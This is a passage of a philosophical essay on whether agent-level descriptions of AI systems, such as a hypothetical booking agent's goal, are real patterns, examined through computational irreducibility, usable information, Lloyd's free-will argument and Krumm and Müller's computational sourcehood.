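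Countless curves pass through the past prices of a share, and each is a pattern in the data, but projectibility requires that a curve also fit next month's prices. The other condition excludes objects such as the one made up of Socrates' nose and the Eiffel Tower, because once we know how the nose and the tower behave, the combined object doesn't help us predict anything more.

Under this criterion, the Martians could not prove that the booking agent's goal is unreal. A being that simulates everything without using any computing resources is not physically possible, so its perspective doesn't count. A possible being with far more computing power than ours might not need the goal, but one possible observer who needs it is enough to make it real. The goal would therefore stay real even if computers became so fast that every actual observer could run the network.

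Ladyman and Ross's criterion makes reality independent of any particular observer, but it still depends on observers' limits, because it requires that from some perspective one cannot track something without the pattern. A very weak observer is as physically possible as a strong one, and may need crude patterns that a slightly better observer would not need.

Others doubt that any such criterion succeeds. In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that we cannot divide the patterns in data into those that correspond to structures in the world and those that do not, so if any are real, all are. One objection is that most of the curves through last year's prices would lose money next year. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on Ladyman and Ross's book, Kyle Stanford raises a different problem. Ladyman and Ross explain why good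 theories predict new phenomena by saying that the theories describe relations that hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. Stanford replies that this only restates the success. Similarly, if we call the booking agent's goal a projectible pattern, we are saying that forecasts based on the goal will keep working, without explaining why.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman offers another test, which does not mention computing power. He says that in science there is more than one kind of evidence for a real object. Chemists and physicists accepted atoms when very different methods gave the same number of them. Gliders fail this test because the only way to find one is to look at the cells. For the booking agent, the test would be whether a goal inferred from its purchases also appears in the "thoughts" it writes and in the activity inside its network, and whether changing that activity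 changes what it buys.

### Observers as part of the physics

Wolfram gives the observer a much larger role. In *Observer Theory* (2023) and related essays, he describes observers like us as computationally bounded, meaning that we can do little computation compared with the systems we observe, so we treat many different states as the same. His main example is the second law of thermodynamics, according to which a gas released from the corner of a room spreads out and does not gather there again. On his account, the collisions between molecules in effect encrypt the gas's simple starting state. An observer who could trace every collision backwards would see that the molecules had all come from the corner, but we can't, so they look random to us. He also argues that the general laws of physics take the form they do partly because of the kind of observers we are.

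If he is right, a much more powerful observer would describe the gas differently. That observer could still confirm that nearly all arrangements of the molecules produce the same pressure on the walls and will keep doing so. Our limits explain why we describe a gas by its pressure and ignore the paths of its molecules, but the pressure would be just as steady without those limits. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, reaches a similar middle position from the study of perception. He suggests, in the spirit of Kant, that our everyday picture of the world represents a structure present in the data reaching our senses.

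### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, give an exact way to say how much a description helps a predictor with given limits. They start from a class V of predictors, such as all those that run within a certain time. Each predictor in V states a probability for every possible outcome, and its penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve for the outcome Y without seeing any evidence, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

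I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V has to include predictors that ignore the evidence, so seeing X can never make the best score worse. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives the mutual information from the discussion of closure.

An encrypted message shows how much the class matters. Suppose Y is 0 for a morning flight and 1 for an evening flight, with equal probability. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali devised a way to encrypt such a bit. In a toy version, the public number is N = 77. To send 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 77 and takes the remainder after dividing by 77. For example, 13² = 169 leaves 15. To send 1, she then multiplies that remainder by 6 and takes the remainder again, so 15 becomes 90, which leaves 13.

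The recipient knows that 77 = 7 × 11. A square divided by 7 can only leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4. The ciphertext 15 leaves 1, so the message is 0, while 13 leaves 6, so the message is 1. Anyone can factor 77, but if N has 600 digits, nobody knows a feasible way to tell ciphertexts of 0 from ciphertexts of 1 without its factors. The table gives the usable information about the flight for three classes of predictor, counting N as part of the ciphertext.

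| Predictors | From the ciphertext | From the decrypted message |
|---|---|---|
| Any computation at all | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Feasible computation, if the best attack is right 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |
| Feasible computation, if no attack beats guessing | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The ciphertext already determines the decrypted message, since a predictor with unlimited computation could factor N and read it. Under the data processing inequality, processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can violate this inequality, because computation can make information usable to a predictor that couldn't use it before.

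Although these numbers are relative to a class of predictors, they are objective. Once we have fixed the class and how often each message occurs, I_V has a single value. A Martian who reads the ciphertext at a glance would agree that we can learn nothing from it. We may still not know the value of I_V. Cryptographers believe that the last row of the table is correct for large N, but nobody has proved it.

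The same comparison applies to the booking agent. For predictors with a few seconds to think, its weights and the pixels of the page carry no usable information about which ticket it will buy, while the description "it wants the cheapest ticket and thinks that the €89 fare is the lowest" carries a lot. For predictors who can run the network, the weights and pixels carry all the information needed to predict the purchase. We can therefore state epistemic autonomy exactly for each class of predictors, and estimate it from data for smaller classes.

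However, a description can score high without being about an agent. Suppose someone runs a copy of the network and writes "07:40 flight" on a piece of paper. For anyone who can read, the paper carries as much usable information about the ticket as any description could, yet it mentions no goals or beliefs. Usable information measures the result of a computation, regardless of who or what computed it.

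### The waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have argued that almost any complicated object runs almost any program if we may interpret its states as we like. For example, a waterfall passes through an enormous number of states. Someone could write a dictionary that matches these states to the states of a chess program, claim that the waterfall plays chess, and even use the dictionary to "predict" its moves.

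The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), suggests looking at how much computation the translation takes. Getting a chess move out of the waterfall requires a program that turns the board position into a question about the water and the state of the water into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any such program there is another that plays equally well, takes similar time and memory, and never consults the waterfall. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing, and the program that interprets it works out the moves. With an ordinary chess computer, translation means reading a move from the screen, and that step could not produce good moves without the computer.

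This gives computation a role that doesn't depend on the observer's limits. The question is how the work is divided between the system and its interpreter, and a Martian with unlimited computing power could still count the steps on each side. The test relies on a conjecture about what no program can do, which is hard to prove, though it gives clear answers in everyday cases. Reading the receipt and comparing fares is enough to check that the booking agent bought the cheapest ticket, but that work would not have operated the website.

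The same problem arises inside neural networks. To support a claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm, interpretability researchers often look for a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's variables. They then copy part of the internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm says it should. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map may be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. One of these assumptions is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's variables itself.

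They also tested this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a sufficiently flexible map, the random networks passed the copying test 100% of the time for an algorithm that solves this task. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can do little computation of their own. But that means assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled limit on complexity once nonlinear maps are allowed.

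Their random networks do suggest a practical version of Aaronson's test. If researchers claim that some numbers inside the booking agent represent the lowest fare seen so far, they can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map works equally well there, its success comes from the map itself and not from anything the network learned. If it works only on the trained network, training produced the structure that the map relies on. This comparison doesn't depend on how much anyone can compute.

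### Networks that became easy to simulate

If agent-level descriptions are autonomous because the underlying system takes so much computation to simulate, they should lose that autonomy when simulation becomes easy. We can check this with networks that were once laborious to simulate and now take almost no time. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. An early version had 198 inputs, 80 neurons in its hidden layer and about 16,000 weights. To choose a move, it scored the position that each legal move would lead to, typically about twenty positions, which took roughly 650,000 operations. Someone working by hand at one operation a second would need more than a week for a single move. A workstation of the time needed a fraction of a second, and a chip that performs 10¹⁵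 operations a second would need less than a billionth of a second.

A person with only pencil and paper cannot predict the program's next move by simulation, but she can predict that it will beat a beginner over a long match. If autonomy depended on how much the predictor can compute, "it is trying to win" would be an autonomous description for her but not for her neighbour with a computer. It would also stop being autonomous for anyone who later bought a computer, even though none of the program's 16,000 weights had changed. It seems more sensible to say that people with computers no longer need the description, but that what it describes is the same. The program still responds to very different dice and opponents with moves that lead to a win.

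Simulating a game takes some twenty million operations on any hardware, while forecasting that the program will win takes a moment's thought. A defender of the argument from cost could point to this permanent advantage. But it is an advantage in efficiency, and the argument's third premise was about descriptions that no predictor can replace. Anyone with a phone can replace the forecast by simulating the game. A list, written in advance, of the games the program was going to win would also save just as much computation.

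The philosopher Christian List defends the reality of agents without appealing to how much computation it takes to predict them. In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), he argues that we should accept as real whatever our best explanations cannot do without, as physicists do with electrons, and that our best explanations of human behaviour refer to agents who have goals and choose between options. He has since applied this view to AI systems. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* notes that his account does not require an agent's behaviour to be unpredictable or undetermined.

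List does hold that agents have alternatives, but these come from coarse-graining. Suppose an agent is choosing between two €89 tickets. Its goals and beliefs leave both choices open, while its weights and the exact pixels on the page determine which one it clicks. A Martian who knows the weights can predict the click, and would agree that the goals and beliefs alone allow either.

Which explanation is best depends partly on the observer, because people have limited minds and prefer explanations they can follow. But an explanation of the booking agent's purchase also has to include what would have changed it, such as a higher baggage fee, and what would not have, such as a different advertisement. These are facts about the agent, so even a predictor with unlimited computing power would have to include them to explain the purchase.

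On List's view, then, faster computers would not give us a reason to stop describing things as agents, but better explanations might. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a description of people so superior that we will stop explaining them by their beliefs. Dennett doubts it, because a description that is more accurate but hardly shorter than the bit map would be too cumbersome to replace the one we use. TD-Gammon already has a rival description that is both short and accurate: the program picks the move with the highest score. Given the scores, this predicts every move without mentioning wants. It doesn't explain why positions that lead to wins have high scores. They do because Tesauro's training procedure adjusted the weights to predict who would win. Someone who knows both facts can explain the program's play without calling it an agent, and could have done so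 in 1992.

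## Whether a predictor must contain the agent it predicts

TD-Gammon is the same program whether or not anyone can simulate it, so an observer's lack of computing power does not make it an agent. But irreducibility might still matter to agency. If nobody can predict an agent's decision without going through the process that produces it, perhaps the decision belongs to the agent in a sense that doesn't depend on the observer.

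Wolfram suggested something like this about people in *A New Kind of Science*. The parts of a brain presumably follow definite laws, but he strongly suspects that their overall behaviour is an irreducible computation, and he believes this is the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will". According to Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]*, universality and undecidability were presumably the basis for a few arguments about free will from the 1940s on.

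*Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who called Wolfram's explanation "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". A will that appears free may not be free, and Bringsjord found no hint in Wolfram's book that Wolfram thinks our decisions actually are. The millionth row of Rule 110 may be as hard to predict as anything a brain does, but we don't think the automaton chose it. Bringsjord's objection is the same distinction between epistemic and ontological autonomy, applied to choices instead of descriptions.

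### Lloyd's decider

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) tries to prove that there is no shortcut for predicting decisions. He treats anything that decides as a computer program, because computers can in principle simulate the known laws of physics. The decider receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no within a time limit that depends on the length of its own program and of the problem. Failing to answer in time counts as no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight.

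Suppose a general predictor, f, could work out any decider's answer to any input within the time limit that deciders must meet. We could then write a decider, g, that takes a program's text, uses f to predict the program's answer when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. Copying the text and reversing the answer add only a few steps to f's running time, so g also meets the limit. But when g is given its own text, it answers yes if f predicts no, and no if f predicts yes. So no such f can exist, and any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

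This is the reasoning behind the time hierarchy theorem, and as with cellular automata, it applies only to predictors that must work for every possible decider. It implies nothing about any particular one. If a program counts to a billion and then always answers no, anyone who has read it can predict the answer immediately. Lloyd nevertheless concludes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. His proof doesn't involve an average, and it doesn't show that people or booking agents are among the hard cases.

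Lloyd's own experience is a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might predict a decision before that person knows it.

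A decider that can simulate any decider, including itself, can't answer every question about its own decisions within its time limit. Lloyd thinks this explains our impression of free will, since we usually find out what we will decide only by deciding. In the test he proposes, a system asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate its reasoning, whether it can at least partly model itself and others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A computer's operating system, which allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs, passes if we assume that it can always get more memory.

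Passing Lloyd's test shows only that a system is likely to believe it has free will. He leaves open whether the belief is true, and notes that someone who thinks determinism rules out free will can take his results as an explanation of the illusion.

### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller think Wolfram and Lloyd focused on the wrong question. Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, experimenters scan John and his apartment perfectly, load the data into a powerful computer and lock it in a safe, where it simulates everything that will happen in the apartment. Krumm and Müller assume, for the sake of argument, that physics is deterministic and computable.

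The simulation's result is that John chooses the omelette. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), describes two possible cases. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the experimenters can tell John that they knew his choice half an hour early, before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe in front of him and point out that the result depended only on the state of his apartment the night before, so his thoughts that morning had no influence on it. Krumm and Müller argue that the answer to whether John has free will must be the same in both cases.

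This seems right. Replacing the computer's processor with a slower one would turn the first case into the second without changing anything about John, so if speed made the difference, his freedom would depend on the hardware in someone else's computer.

Krumm and Müller focus on what the simulation has to contain rather than on its speed. They ask whether the computer, in some sense, also had to think about John's wife. If it could predict the omelette by a completely unrelated process, John may rightly worry that his thoughts didn't matter. But if every successful simulation contains a counterpart of those thoughts, we could identify John with the structure of his thoughts and emotions, whatever matter they are in. The safe would then have contained a second instance of John, and he would be the source of the choice in both places. Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood. It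 is a form of compatibilism, the view that agents can be free in a deterministic world.

A predictor's speed is still evidence about what it contains. The definition of computational sourcehood requires copies of the process's states to appear one after another, so a predictor that takes a thousand steps to forecast a million cannot contain them all. A large shortcut therefore refutes sourcehood. The absence of a fast shortcut doesn't establish it, because a slow predictor may compute the answer differently. For example, the only known shortcut for the pseudorandom generator that works by repeated squaring requires the prime factors of a very large number. A computer with unlimited time could find these by trial and error, then calculate the millionth remainder without most of the earlier ones. The generator may therefore be irreducible in practice, but it has no computational sourcehood.

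### What counts as containing a simulation

Krumm and Müller formalize the idea by treating John as a Turing machine T and the computer in the safe as a universal machine U. Given a description p of T and an input x, U produces T's output on x. They conjecture that for a large class of machines T, every universal machine does this on most inputs by passing through exact copies of T's successive states, in some suitable form.

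A universal machine from a textbook by Fred Hennie behaves this way. Its tape holds a list of T's rules, an encoded copy of T's tape, and a small area for T's current state and the symbol T is reading. In each cycle, the machine looks up the rule for that state and symbol, writes the new symbol, and moves a marker to the next cell. Anyone can then read T's complete configuration off the tape. In symbols,

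C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(p, x, τ(t))),

where C_T(x, t) is the configuration of T after t steps, τ(t) is the number of steps that U takes to simulate them, and φ is a rule for reading one configuration off the other. U may be far slower than T without affecting the equation.

It is hard to decide which read-out rules to allow. If φ may only copy what it reads, a machine can simulate only machines that go through the same states as itself, but if φ may be any computable function, a clock can simulate everything. Suppose the clock ignores its input and writes one more 1 on its tape at each step. A read-out rule could count 5,000 ones, take John's starting state from the input and run John for 5,000 steps itself. By the equation, the clock would have simulated John. As with the waterfall that plays chess, the interpreter does all the computing. A time limit on φ doesn't help, because φ needs at least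 enough time to read the tape, and the time it takes to read 5,000 ones is enough to run John for 5,000 steps.

A time limit can also exclude a genuine simulation. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that follows T step by step but keeps T's working memory encrypted. Each memory cell has a key bit that takes extremely long to compute, and if the key bit is 1, the machine stores the opposite of the cell's true value. It decrypts only the cell it needs at each moment, then encrypts it again. Any rule that read off T's whole configuration would have to recompute the keys, so no quick rule can find T, even though the machine goes through all of T's steps. The argument is informal and rests on three stated assumptions. Krumm and Müller take the two examples to show that sourcehood needs a different approach from that of Zwirn and Delahaye, who limit how long it may take to recover the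 original process.

Their last proposal is that φ should preserve structure, so that a small change in T's configuration corresponds to a small change in U's. Hennie's machine meets this condition, because changing one symbol on T's tape means changing only a few on U's. The clock does not, as Krumm and Müller prove by counting. Some n-bit inputs make a universal machine write a very long output before it halts. If the output has N bits, there are N ways to change a single bit. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺³ᵏ configurations of the clock lie within k changes of a given one. If n is 100 and N is 2⁴⁰⁰, fewer than N clock configurations lie within 100 changes, too few to represent every way of changing one bit.

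The encrypted machine passes this test, because altering one bit of T's memory alters one encrypted bit. But many modern ciphers encrypt whole blocks, so altering one bit of the message alters about half the bits in its block. A machine using such a cipher would fail the test even though it goes through every step of T. Krumm and Müller doubt that counting changed bits is the best way to measure closeness, and they leave finding a better one to future work. Like the 2021 version, the published paper has neither an exact statement of the conjecture nor a proof.

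It is also unclear which machines the conjecture covers. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that, given n bits, computes the 2ⁿth prime number, discards it and outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise this machine's description and stop, so they exclude machines that are trivial or extremely wasteful. But the same trick works on efficient programs. Suppose T sorts fares by one efficient method, and another method is just as efficient. A universal machine could recognise T's description and use the other method, and it would still produce the right output for every machine and input.

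The 2023 version has one class of machines that every universal machine must simulate step by step. Only machines whose outputs no other method can produce could belong to that class, and proving that a machine qualifies is as hard as proving that Rule 110 is irreducible. The 2021 version avoids this problem by allowing the class to depend on the universal machine U, but John might then be the source of his choices relative to some computers and not others.

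Even a proof that a predictor must contain the agent it predicts would apply only to universal machines, which have to reproduce the exact output of any program. Lloyd's wife could not have reproduced the exact output of her husband's brain, but she didn't need to in order to predict which dish he would choose.

### From autonomy to undecidability and back

Azadi argues that a system's autonomy implies undecidable questions about its future, and that undecidability implies irreducibility. He concludes that unpredictability is part of what it means to be an autonomous agent. The argument fails at several points, beginning with his definition of irreducibility. A process P that turns an input i into an output P(i) is irreducible, he says, if for almost all inputs

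K(P(i) | i) ≥ running time of P on i − c.

Here c is a constant, and K(P(i) | i) is the length of the shortest program that produces P(i) when given i. But P is such a program, so K cannot exceed the length of P by more than a fixed amount. The condition fails as soon as the running time grows beyond that limit. A program for Rule 110 might take 1,000 bits. Finding the millionth row from a single black cell takes about half a trillion updates. The definition would therefore require that no program much shorter than half a trillion bits could find that row, but the 1,000-bit program does. Rule 110 is reducible by this definition, and so is every process that runs longer on larger inputs.

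The same mistake affects Azadi's claim that an irreducible system generates new information at every step. He states that the shortest description of the system's history, given its starting state, grows in proportion to the number of steps. But a program that generates the history from that state needs only the rule and the number of steps, and doubling the number of steps adds about one binary digit to the program. The notes on Wolfram Science already describe incompressible information as rather different from computational irreducibility. Azadi also defines irreducibility in words, as the absence of a significantly faster method. That version avoids the mistake but requires lower bounds that nobody has proved. He takes the irreducibility of Rule 110 as established by Cook and Wolfram, although Cook proved only that the rule is universal.

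His step from autonomy to universality has a different flaw. He tries to show that any system that meets his three conditions for autonomy (internal states, internal logic and two-way contact with the environment) is universal. To do this, he matches each state of a universal Turing machine with a state of the agent and defines the agent's internal logic to follow the machine's rules. But his conditions guarantee only that the agent has some states and some logic, not that it has enough states for the matching or that anyone may choose its logic.

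A script can store which of two travel sites it checked last, check the other one next, and buy a ticket if the fare is under €100. Such a script meets all three conditions but cannot compute anything else. Azadi adds that the agent must aim at arbitrary goals. If these include carrying out arbitrary computations, the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. If they don't, the script remains a counterexample.

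The last step, from undecidability to irreducibility, also fails. Azadi supposes that a shortcut exists and uses it to check future states one by one until some property appears. Ordinary simulation can do the same, and neither method can confirm that the property will never appear, so a shortcut wouldn't contradict undecidability. Some systems have both undecidable futures and large shortcuts. For example, a program could run one step of a universal machine at moments 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and wait in between. No method can tell in every case whether the universal machine will halt, but the program's state after a million moments depends on only 20 steps of that machine, which anyone can compute directly.

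Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency or autonomy, however complex they become. He considers any sourcehood we attribute to them a structural simulation of agency. He relies on the biologist Johannes Jaeger, who holds that AI cannot go beyond algorithms. Azadi's definition of sourcehood also includes biological conditions, such as using energy from the environment to maintain the agent's own organisation. But the agents in his theorems consist of a set of states and a rule for updating them, so they are algorithms too. If the theorems were sound, they would apply to a suitable computer as well as to an animal.

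### Costly determination

Jérôme Clech's *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, an unrefereed preprint of September 2026, rejects attempts to derive freedom from computational difficulty. It describes an agent whose internal policy fixes every action but takes more than polynomial time to evaluate. Nobody may be able to predict the agent in practice, but its prior state still determines its actions as fully as if the policy took one step to evaluate.

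The preprint requires more of an agent than Krumm and Müller do. The complete state before the act, together with the laws, must leave more than one continuation possible, and the agent, not some outside event, must be the source of the continuation that occurs. A fair coin meets the first requirement but fails the second. John fails the first because the thought experiment assumes deterministic physics, and he would still fail it if every simulation had to contain a replica of his thoughts. He could still be the source of his choices in what the preprint calls a reduced sense, since they may express his values. A booking agent whose software draws its tokens at random would be in the same position as someone who lets a coin decide.

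Whatever one thinks of the further requirements, how much work it takes to calculate an outcome has no bearing on whether earlier events fix it. This doesn't refute Krumm and Müller, who accept determinism and ask only whether the agent can still be the source of its actions. The preprint grants that a determined agent may be free in the compatibilist sense. The remaining disagreement is about whether freedom requires an open future, which no theorem about computation could settle.

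### Copies and distilled networks

If a computer predicts a neural network's behavior by running a copy of its weights, the copy goes through the same internal states as the original. It therefore contains whatever agent the original contains, whether it runs twenty times faster or slower. This holds even though the forecast uses no description of the agent's goals. For example, if the original keeps track of the lowest fare and acts on it, so does the copy.

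A distilled network may be different, because engineers train it only to match the large network's outputs. Suppose a page lists fares of €120, €95, €110 and €89. The large network reads down the list and keeps the lowest fare so far, which is 120, then 95, 95 and 89. The small network compares the fares in pairs, finds 95 and 89, and then picks 89. Both networks will choose the same ticket on every page. But if the third fare changes from €110 to €90, the large network's lowest fare after three steps changes from 95 to 90, while the small network's intermediate results are still 95 and 89, so no part of its calculation corresponds to the lowest of the first three fares.

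If such a small network existed, it would reproduce the large network's choices without simulating step by step how the large network makes them. The large network would then not be the computational source of its choices in Krumm and Müller's sense. Yet both networks would still have the goal of finding the cheapest ticket, even though they pursue it through different processes. Sourcehood concerns the exact sequence of states, which is much more detailed than an agent-level description.

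Sourcehood is also too general to pick out agents. The class of machines that Krumm and Müller have in mind is large, and a machine that runs Rule 110 might well belong to it. If a network with goals had sourcehood, any universal machine that reproduced its outputs would have to contain those goals. But we would still need to test whether the network had goals, as we would for any agent, for example by adding a baggage fee to see whether it still buys the cheapest ticket.

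Researchers could use a real pair of networks to test how much of the large network's process the distilled one keeps. They could find the numbers in the large network that seem to represent the lowest fare so far, change them partway through a run, and see which ticket it then buys. They could then look for a small change in the distilled network that has the same effect on this and other pages. If they found one for most such changes, the distilled network would have kept much of the process, even though its training rewarded only the outputs. If they found none, the two networks would be producing the same outputs by different processes, and their outputs might differ on a kind of page that neither had seen in training.
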